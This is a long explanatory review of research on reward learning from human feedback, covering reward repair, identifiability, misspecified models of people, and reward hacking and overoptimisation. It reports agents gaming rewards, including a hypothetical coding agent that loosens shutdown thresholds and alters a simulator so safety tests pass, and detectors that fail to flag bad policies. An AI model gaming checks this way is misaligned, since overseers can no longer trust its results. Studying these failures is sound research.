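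This preference for lowering scores is most useful when the written reward scores bad behaviour too highly, but it can fail if the reward undervalues the best behaviour. For example, a fourth route through the garden might be better than all the others but have a written score of 2. Once the robot used the hall, the owner would prefer its runs to the kitchen runs. The written reward already ranks the hall above the kitchen, so the corrections would stop and the robot might never try the garden.

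### What the theorems cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the total regret of one version of their method grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also relies on extra exploration, in which the program compares the two policies it is most uncertain about when comparing the agent with the reference policy would not be informative enough.

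Finding those two policies is intractable in complex tasks, so the team left out the extra exploration in its main experiments. The regret theorem therefore does not apply to the version they tested. A second theorem covers that version and guarantees that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But this theorem assumes that people judge by regret and make no mistakes, whereas the simulated people in the experiments judged by total reward and sometimes chose the worse run.

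### Four faulty rewards

The experiments used four benchmarks that Alexander Pan and colleagues had used to study reward hacking. In each, an agent trained on the written reward behaves badly:

| Task | Behaviour under the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | Stays at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Controlling a fleet of cars at a motorway entrance | Blocks the entrance so that traffic already on the motorway stays fast | 361 |
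| Giving insulin to a simulated patient | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Keeps them strict even when infections are low | 6,241 |

The repaired rewards produced agents that did better than the reference policy in all four tasks. Across nine training runs per task, the method significantly outperformed every alternative at some stage in every task except traffic control. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and Cao and colleagues' method. After the first round of comparisons, no alternative significantly outperformed the method in any task.

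The tomato grid shows why Cao and colleagues' method performed poorly here. Its agent headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. The program compared only runs by this agent, and the simulated person preferred the runs that watered more of those three tomatoes. The correction therefore raised the reward in that part of the grid, and the agent never explored the rest. But comparing runs with a reference policy was not enough without the two penalties, because the program overvalued whatever the reference policy did and the agent started to copy it.

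The reference policy does not have to be good. A randomly initialised one worked about as well as the original in most tests, because it still gave the simulated person something to compare with the agent's behaviour. The written reward matters more. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a random neural network, which had no information about the task, the method did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato grid.

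New agents trained from scratch on the repaired rewards did well in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, however, performance got worse when training continued for much longer than it had during the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair.

### What each method asks of the person

| Method | The person's job | Tests with people |
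|---|---|---|
| Active inverse reward design | Choose between reward functions or set a few weights | None |
| Separate rewards for each environment | Write several rewards | 30 and 60 people in the main studies, 240 in further tests |
| Environments proposed by the agent | Write or revise a reward after each proposal | 14 robotics experts |
| Residual reward models | Supply a starting reward, unless it has another source, and compare short clips | Five volunteers on one task |
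| Preference-Based Reward Repair | Supply a reward and a reference policy, and compare long runs | None |

The amount of work in the last row could be a serious obstacle. Even at five seconds per comparison, roughly what Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed for very short clips, the 6,241 comparisons in one round of the pandemic task would take nearly nine hours. The task's runs last 192 steps and involve trade-offs between health, the economy and politics. The comparisons come from only 158 runs, though, so a person who could rank those runs would not have to judge every pair separately. Nobody has tested whether people can rank them reliably.

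Designers may also need help before they have a reward to revise. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) presents a workflow that starts from a task description, helps the designer turn objectives into reward terms, and then uses comparisons to narrow down the weights.

With Preference-Based Reward Repair, the owner who never thought to mention the rug would see the robot cross it in the first round, because an agent trained on the written reward does so. If the robot had learned on a bare floor, she would see nothing wrong. Of these five methods, only He and Dragan's could then propose a floor with a rug, and only if the simulator included rugs.

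## What must be assumed about the person, and what if it is false?

Each method makes its own assumptions about what a person's signal measures and what the person knows. If an assumption is false, the agent learns the wrong thing in a way that depends on the assumption.

| Method | Assumed meaning of the signal | Assumed knowledge | Error if this is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added reward | An amount of reward, on the same scale as the environment's | How rewards add up over time | The agent goes in circles to collect praise, or ignores a correction that is too small |
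| TAMER | A verdict on an action's long-term worth | Where each action leads | The agent repeats actions that only look good, or drops good ones when the trainer becomes stricter |
| COACH | How much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour | What the agent usually does | Uneven generosity strengthens the wrong action |
| Policy shaping | Whether the action is the best one, with a known error rate | The best action in each state | A repeated mistake counts as fresh evidence each time |
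| Comparisons | Which clip contains more reward | The reward for each step shown | The agent may mistake good prospects for reward, and end or prolong runs as a result |
| Inverse reward design | That the proxy reward leads to good behaviour in training | How the agent behaves in training under each possible proxy | Bad behaviour in training counts as evidence of what the designer wants |

The signals alone rarely show that an assumption about the person is false. For example, a TAMER agent's ratings may fall because its behaviour has got worse or because its trainer has become stricter.

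### One template for most signals

Several of these assumptions are versions of a single model, which Jeon and colleagues call reward-rational choice. It has three parts:

- a set of options that the person chose from
- a meaning for each option, which is the robot behaviour that it stands for
- a noisily rational choice between those behaviours

In a comparison, each clip represents the behaviour it shows, and in inverse reward design, each reward function represents the behaviour it causes in training. Praise and criticism fit if the agent interprets them as comparing its behaviour with what the person expected. Added reward does not fit, because the agent uses the number as given. TAMER and COACH also treat feedback as a quantity, although a designer could reinterpret each button press as a choice.

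The template also covers behaviour that nobody intended as feedback. A person who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. If a robot finds a spotless carpet where people could have taken a short cut, it can infer that they have probably been avoiding the carpet on purpose. The same reasoning applies to instructions. A person who tells a robot not to go into the water doesn't want it to stay still, or they would have said so.

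Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using the noise formula. If the agent's only information is how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the formula gives the most random pattern of choices consistent with that average. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

An agent can be wrong about any of the three parts. Even if it is right about all of them, the data may not be enough to identify the reward.

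### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a robot slips on one step in ten when it crosses a wet patch, and consider two possible reward functions for that step:

- Reward A: 0 for a normal step and −10 for a slip, which averages −1
- Reward B: −2 for a normal step and +8 for a slip, which also averages −1

A person would steer the robot the same way under either reward, so no number of demonstrations on this floor can distinguish the two. Researchers call this partial identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards each kind of data cannot distinguish, assuming unlimited data and a person who fits the model exactly. Demonstrations by a noisily rational person cannot rule out any exchange like the one between A and B, or any potential-based bonus. Demonstrations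 by a perfect planner rule out less, because they show which action is best but not by how much.

Comparisons can do better, because a person can compare a clip that contains a slip with one that doesn't. If the clips vary in length and the noise formula is exactly right, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen in the training environment, but not for events that can't happen there, such as driving into lava when the environment has none.

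Noisy answers are more informative than perfect ones. An owner who always picks the detour over the rug shows only that she prefers it. If she picks it 58% of the time, an agent given β = 0.1 can calculate that the detour is worth about 3 points more. But this estimate depends entirely on how often she makes mistakes, so it is only as reliable as the formula used to model them.

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data would lead to an acceptable result. A robot that stays on the original wet floor can use A or B equally well. In a fixed environment, most kinds of data identify the reward well enough to find the best policy. Perfect comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain. An owner may rank a quick clean trip above a slow one, and a slow one above wheel marks on the rug. The robot can't work out from her ranking whether to accept a slow trip or gamble on an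 even chance of the other two.

On a new floor where half the steps end in a slip, reward A averages −5 per step and reward B averages +3, so a robot that had learned B would seek out the wet patch. Skalse and colleagues prove that this error has no limit. If a move's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, the average reward the robot has learned for that move could be any number. The proof applies when the data can't distinguish rewards like A and B, and when the reward function scores where a move ends. A function that scores only the current state and the action doesn't have this particular ambiguity.

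### Choosing when several rewards fit

Most methods pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the action that loses least in the worst case across all the rewards that fit.

On the six-cell floor, an owner who drives around the rug shows that her penalty for crossing it is at least 1.88. Suppose the highest plausible penalty is 10. On a new floor, the detour scores 4 points less than crossing before the penalty, and the robot has to commit to one route. Crossing could score up to 6 points less than the detour, if the penalty is 10, while the detour could score at most 2.12 points less than crossing, if the penalty is 1.88. The robot should therefore take the detour. A method that happened to pick a penalty of 3 would cross and might lose 6 points.

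Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss, here 2.12, the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If the designer can't accept a loss that large, the robot needs more feedback. When the task is to choose a policy, Lazzati and Metelli measure loss against the best policy under the same reward, so adding a constant to the value of every route doesn't change the loss. This avoids the problem that made Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at worst-case planning fail.

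The Rob-ReL algorithm covers only the narrower task of estimating how strongly someone would prefer one policy to another. The paper proves how much data and computation the algorithm needs, but tests it only in an illustrative experiment.

The worst case is also reliable only if the true penalty is among the candidates. If the owner took the detour by mistake, her real penalty might be 0, which the robot has already ruled out. The designer can allow for small mistakes by assuming only that her route was within, say, 1 point of the best. That lowers the smallest possible penalty to 0.88 and raises the worst-case loss of the detour to 3.12.

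### Different goals or bad planning?

If the agent doesn't know how well a person plans, the ambiguity gets much worse. Two explanations of the owner's detour are:

- She dislikes wheel marks and is good at avoiding them.
- She likes wheel marks and is so bad at getting them that she always does the opposite of what she should.

Both predict the same behaviour in every environment, so watching her on more floors would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner that turns it into behaviour. They show that any reward function can explain any behaviour if the agent may choose the planner freely. Whatever policy the agent then adopts, its loss under some reward function would be at least half the largest possible loss.

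Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that this preference doesn't help. Some of the shortest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that their only goal is to take exactly the actions they take. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify the size of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the goals and the planner of a realistic account adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't rule out the reversed version either.

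The proofs require a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that realistic accounts are longer than absurd ones. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on these details. An agent needs some assumption about how people's goals relate to their behaviour, and it can't get that assumption from behaviour alone. They call this a normative assumption. Noisy rationality is one, and it excludes the owner who always does the opposite of what she wants.

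### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters how much error a method can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judged this by two standards. The weaker requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

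A model that assumes perfect planning tolerates no error by either standard. The noisily rational model meets the weaker standard for anyone who takes every action at least sometimes and the best actions most often. It meets the stricter standard only if the sole error is a wrong β, which rescales the reward.

Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about how actions affect the environment. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.8 can take 6 points now or 10 points three steps later. The later points are worth only 5.1 to them now, so they take the 6. An agent that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 will conclude that the later reward is less than 7 points. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor almost arbitrarily.

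These results require an exact match and assume unlimited data, so they don't show how much a small mismatch distorts the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and reached two very different answers. They proved that in tasks with continuous actions, a person can differ from the agent's model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a huge error in the inferred reward. But the hypothetical person in their proof deviates from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and a real person's bias is unlikely to follow that pattern.

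Their second theorem gives an upper limit:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × difference between the person and the model

The constant c measures how sharply the data favour one reward over its neighbours. If c is 0.5 and the difference is 0.1, the error is at most 0.4. If c is 0.01, the limit rises to 20, which may be too high to be useful. The theorem also requires preferences to change smoothly. For instance, once a person has come to prefer an option as its reward increases, further increases must not make them switch back.

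Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were too impatient or had false beliefs about their control over a machine. Small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. The team then collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the team made the agent's model more like the players, its estimate of the reward steadily improved. However, the only unknown in the reward was the position of the landing pad, and the team improved the model by mixing in a copy of the players' own behaviour, which is a more reliable method than a real designer would have.

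Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measured error. A reward of +0.01 for the detour and −0.01 for the rug is numerically close to its opposite, though the two lead to opposite behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes the numbers very different without changing the behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that ignores scale and potential-based bonuses, and is zero only when two rewards rank all policies identically. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

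The two teams disagree less than it seems, because Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward, while Hong and colleagues' upper limit applies on average and under conditions that may not hold for real people. The evidence supports using these models for narrow tasks where someone can check the result, but a model of the person that seems nearly right is not enough reason to trust the reward inferred from it.

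### One mistake and a high β

The tolerance for a wrong β depends on having plenty of data. With only a few signals, β can decide what the agent does.

Suppose the owner minds the rug by 5 points and her real β is 0.5, so she picks the wrong recording about 17% of the time. The agent starts with even odds on whether she minds. She picks the crossing by mistake, and then picks the detour when asked again. The noisy-choice formula gives these probabilities that she minds:

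| β the agent assumes | After the mistake | After one correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 5 | 1 in 6 million | 0.2% |

Crossing earns 3.12 less reward than the detour if the owner minds and 1.88 more if she doesn't, so a robot that maximises average reward should take the detour once the probability that she minds passes 38%. After her second answer, the robot with the correct β takes the detour and the other two still cross. The robot that assumed a β of 5 would have had almost no reason to ask a second time, because it was already nearly certain.

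A second correct choice would bring all three probabilities above 38%. But if the owner keeps picking the crossing because the rug is hard to see in the recording, each further answer makes all three robots more confident in the wrong conclusion, and their confidence grows faster when β is high.

### Options the person never had

An agent may also be wrong about which options the person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its bright packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

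The same could happen with the rug. If the owner drives the robot across it because she believes a chair blocks the other route, her choice isn't evidence of whether she minds, so the robot's belief that she does should stay at 50%. A robot that assumes she considered both routes will take her choice as a sign that she doesn't mind.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people giving demonstrations on four small grids with lava. They compared a robot that was given the person's real options with one that assumed a different set. In most cases, the mistake did not change the robot's behaviour. When the person's best option was also the best in the robot's set, mistakes were harmless on average. The robot lost 0.04 points if it assumed too few options and gained 0.04 if it assumed too many.

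Results were worst when the person lacked the best option and had options outside the set the robot assumed. The loss then averaged 2.06 points and reached as high as 24.7. In one such case, every route available to the person was long and crossed lava, and she chose the least bad one. The robot assumed she had only better routes to choose from, so it inferred that she wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible.

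Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, because that makes this kind of reversal less likely. The peanut example shows that this is not always safe. Most of their option sets were random, and only one test used a plausible human bias. In that test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot treated her as having also rejected a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This small misunderstanding led to a loss of 0.67 points.

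### Doing a task or teaching it

The third possible error is misreading what an action means. Suppose a person can reach a goal by pavement or by an equally long route over grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, someone who just wants to get there might take either route, but someone teaching a robot would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. The chance that grass is forbidden rises to 67% if the robot assumes the person is just doing the task, and to 100% if it assumes the person is teaching. Assuming the person is teaching helps the robot learn faster from a real teacher, but can lead it to a false conclusion when the person isn't teaching.

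Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that a robot does at least as well when it wrongly assumes the person is just doing the task as when it wrongly assumes the person is teaching. They call a person who is just doing the task "literal", and use the same word for a robot that assumes so. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher chooses actions to help that robot. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because it already makes the best possible inference.

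Milli and Dragan tested this on demonstrations from 60 people in small grids, where each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Some participants earned points only for their own route, while others also earned points for what a learner would do after seeing it. Consistent with the theorem, assuming that people were teaching when they weren't gave worse results than the opposite mistake. But even with people who were trying to teach, the robot designed for teaching demonstrations did no better than the literal one. They attribute this to people varying in how much they teach.

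To correct for this, they let the robot estimate how much each person was teaching, but it made no difference. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions more accurately can still lead to worse inferences about what those people want. Designers therefore can't count on the steady improvement that Hong and colleagues found in Lunar Lander.

### Ways to depend less on the model

**Learning the person's biases.** In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) found that an agent needs to know which bias a person has to infer their reward well. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more harm than the differences between biases. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away, and the agent concludes that the two are worth about the same. Hong and colleagues cite work by Siddharth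 Reddy and colleagues in which an agent inferred a better reward by also learning a person's false beliefs about how a machine moves. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases more generally, from demonstrations on many similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's result explains why some prior knowledge is necessary.

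**Combining several kinds of signal.** Under the template, an agent can multiply the probabilities of a demonstration, a correction and a press of the off switch, giving each its own β. Jeon and colleagues found in their experiments that demonstrations were the most useful signal at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. They also suggest that a person's choice of feedback is itself evidence, since someone who hits the off switch has decided that a correction would not be enough. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources with different ambiguities leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. They add that most sources have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so data from several environments may help more. But if the owner misunderstands what the robot can do, that error could distort her demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, and an agent that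 multiplies their probabilities would count it three times.

**Keeping track of uncertainty.** *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. The team compared a model's responses before and after training, and inferred a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain the change. Each new batch of responses should narrow the distribution. If a batch widens it, something may be wrong with the assumptions. If uncertainty is high for a particular response, the inferred reward may not apply there. When the team trained a language model on the average inferred reward, its toxic output fell about as much as it did with the real reward. But the real reward came from a program that detects toxic text, so the study didn't test how well the method works when the feedback reflects human biases. The method also fixes its equivalent of β in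 advance. If that value is too high, the distribution will narrow too quickly, as the robot's beliefs about the rug did.

**Borrowing assumptions from language models.** Stuart Russell has questioned whether Armstrong and Mindermann's result matters in practice. When Garry Kasparov won a chess game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, nobody thought he had tried to lose and failed. But a parent playing a small child may be trying to lose, and people use context to tell the two cases apart. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about such contexts. In an informal test, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was given a prompt in which Kasparov made a weak move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake. Its output was that he definitely wanted to win. When the prompt made his young daughter the opponent, the output was that he probably cared more about encouraging her.

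This is consistent with the impossibility result, because the assumptions come from what people have written about each other and not from Kasparov's moves. The evidence is a few prompts with obvious answers, and nobody turned those answers into a reward function or trained an agent on it. A robot would also have to connect the words to what it sees, since it might know that people dislike wheel marks on rugs but fail to recognise a rug.

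## When does a higher proxy reward stop meaning a better result?

An agent searches for behaviour that scores well on its reward function, however the designer arrived at that function. Early in training, a rising score usually goes with better behaviour. With more training, or a more capable agent, the score may keep rising while the result gets worse.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. On the six-cell floor, crossing the rug scores higher than the detour on the written reward but lower on the true reward, so this pair is hackable.

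Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the steps the base policy takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Suppose the robot's base policy takes the detour on nine trips out of ten. Over the steps of those trips, weighted by the discount factor, the written and true rewards have a correlation of 0.73. The base policy earns an average true return of −2.29. Training on the written reward makes the robot cross the rug every time, which lowers the true return to −5.10, so this is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition too. But if the base policy already crossed the rug on every trip, training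 would change nothing, and the same behaviour would not count as reward hacking. By this definition, the guarantee Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove for reward repair rules out reward hacking relative to their reference policy.

Skalse and colleagues' definition needs no base policy, but it is very strict. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner, and the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, leaving out the kitchen is harmless, because a higher proxy score never comes with fewer clean rooms. But if the robot can act at random, a higher proxy score can mean fewer clean rooms on average. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise scores 0.5 on the proxy and gives the owner half a clean room on average, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and gives the owner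 one.

Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, once policies can involve chance, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. To see why, suppose two rewards are unhackable. Then some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Consider an agent that tosses a weighted coin at the start to choose which of these two policies to follow. Any other policy has the same value as some weighting of the coin under the proxy, and as some weighting under the true reward. If the two weightings differ, a weighting between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the rewards are hackable after all. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not avoid the problem.

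A proxy reward can be hackable without being hacked in practice. The definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, even if no training process would ever find those policies. Whether training finds such a pair depends on how extensively it searches.

### Good correlation, bad result

A proxy that correlates with the true goal in ordinary behaviour may not do so in the unusual behaviour that optimisation can produce. Among human drivers, high average speed goes with short journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy for journey time. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road and stay there, as the agent did when it blocked the motorway entrance in the reward-repair experiments.

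Noise alone would cause a milder problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 2 points above average in true reward. In this model, the expected true reward rises half as fast as the proxy but never falls as the proxy rises. When the true reward does fall, the proxy must have another kind of error, such as errors that are largest for unusual behaviour.

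Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as agents become better at optimising. They used simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies up a river. They made nine proxies by altering the true rewards in three ways:

- changing the weights, for example by penalising lane changes too little
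- measuring the same idea differently, for example by speed instead of journey time
- measuring only part of it, for example by monitoring speed only near the slip road

They then trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size. In the traffic task, small networks let their car merge, which slowed the others slightly, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. Tests on small networks would have given little warning of this.

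Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In Riverraid, longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking where the proxy and true rewards were strongly positively correlated, even in the trained agents.

Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more, although some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start. The count of five failures depends on what the researchers chose to call the true reward. In their insulin task, the true reward was based on the cost to a patient with little money, and the proxy was based on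 the patient's health risk. Larger networks counted as failing because they gave more insulin, which cost the patient more. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small trusted network. One detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time in a traffic task but 45% of the time in the pandemic task, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Every detector they tried did poorly on at least one task.

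### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, so the experiment leaves out errors in human judgement.

They optimised against the small models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the program generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved from the original language model, they used the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence,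 the true score followed two curves:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n curve would peak at d = 2.5 and return to zero at d = 5, where over-optimisation would have cancelled the whole gain. The team fitted this curve on samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

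Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did hardly better than chance. Developers commonly penalise KL divergence from the original model to prevent over-optimisation, but this penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not improve the true score at any given distance from the original model, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

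*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that fit the language model directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model. The curve that described reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

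Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Past a KL divergence of about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, optimising harder gains nothing more and risks over-optimisation. More data helps very slowly, because the predicted peak true score grows with √(log M). Doubling √(log M) from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the peak true score followed the predicted curve closely as the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. The experiments used a large reward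 model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues did, and reweighted or selected existing responses rather than training a new policy.

### How much would the designer have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a reward function must contain before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise it. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. In their example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company can forbid both tricks once it knows about them, but nobody could list all such tricks in advance.

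The paper calls performance catastrophic when true reward, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, falls below a threshold between two reference values. The higher one, the contemporary value, is the best that a policy can do with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Such a policy is useless but harmless. For example, a robot following it might fall over and lie there. The lower one, the primordial value, is the best average result when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. According to the paper, this value should be close to zero and much worse than the contemporary value, because the agent would competently rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

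The main theorem says that to stay above the threshold,

information in the proxy about the true reward ≥ D / p

Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. Here p is that chance for the most attainable outcome. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one landing heads with a probability equal to the threshold and the other with a probability slightly above the primordial value, so it grows with the gap between the threshold and the primordial value. If the threshold is 0.5 and the primordial value is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must then contain at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two clips gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons.

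Dividing by p makes the requirement large. The division is needed because the designer has to fix the reward before the agent learns which outcomes it can reach. Any single safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the reward has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes for the agent to have a good chance of reaching one.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy perfectly. It also assumes that the true reward is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable, and that each outcome's reward is independent of every other's, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about the next. A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with the same reward, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be either all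 attainable or all unattainable.

This is the weakest step in the argument. An agent could not produce one exact record of next year's electricity data, but it could very probably produce some record in which the power stayed on. If outcomes are grouped that broadly, p is close to 1 and the theorem requires only about 4 bits. The danger therefore depends on how far a person's judgement of one outcome carries over to others, which the theorems assume rather than estimate.

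A third theorem shows that, however little information the designer provides, optimising some proxy by some limited amount will beat the contemporary value, provided that the harmless policies are not all equally good. The theorem does not provide a way to find the right amount. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the reward while the agent works, but their theorems do not cover this. The theorems also do not cover a language model that has finished training, because it no longer explicitly maximises a reward.

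### Mistakes that help

Real training algorithms do not jump to the policy with the highest proxy reward. They move towards it gradually, and their path determines which mistakes in the proxy matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, where training on one response has no direct effect on the scores of others, each response gets a push equal to

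its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model gives an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.62. Training pushes the model toward each response by its probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent response and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The model soon gives the mediocre response almost every time. The average is then close to 0.8, and the excellent response, now even rarer, gets hardly any push.

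If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.98. The excellent response then gets a push of 0.020 and the mediocre one gets −0.004, so training moves directly toward the excellent response. Shang and colleagues prove that this mistake can save an arbitrarily long time if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

| Mistake in the proxy | Effect on training |
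|---|---|
| A high score for a bad response | Harmful: can cause reward hacking |
| A middling score for a bad response that the model often gives | Harmful: training can stall there |
| A wrong score that is still below the starting average | Usually harmless, unless the response is the best one |
| A wrong score for a response that the model hardly ever gives | Harmless if training is short enough |
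| A low score for a mediocre response that the model often gives | Can help |

The guarantee behind the fourth row weakens quickly as training gets longer, so the row may not conflict with the evidence that optimisation exploits rare behaviour. The mistake stays harmless only if the response's starting probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Best-of-n sampling with a large n also searches directly for rare, high-scoring responses.

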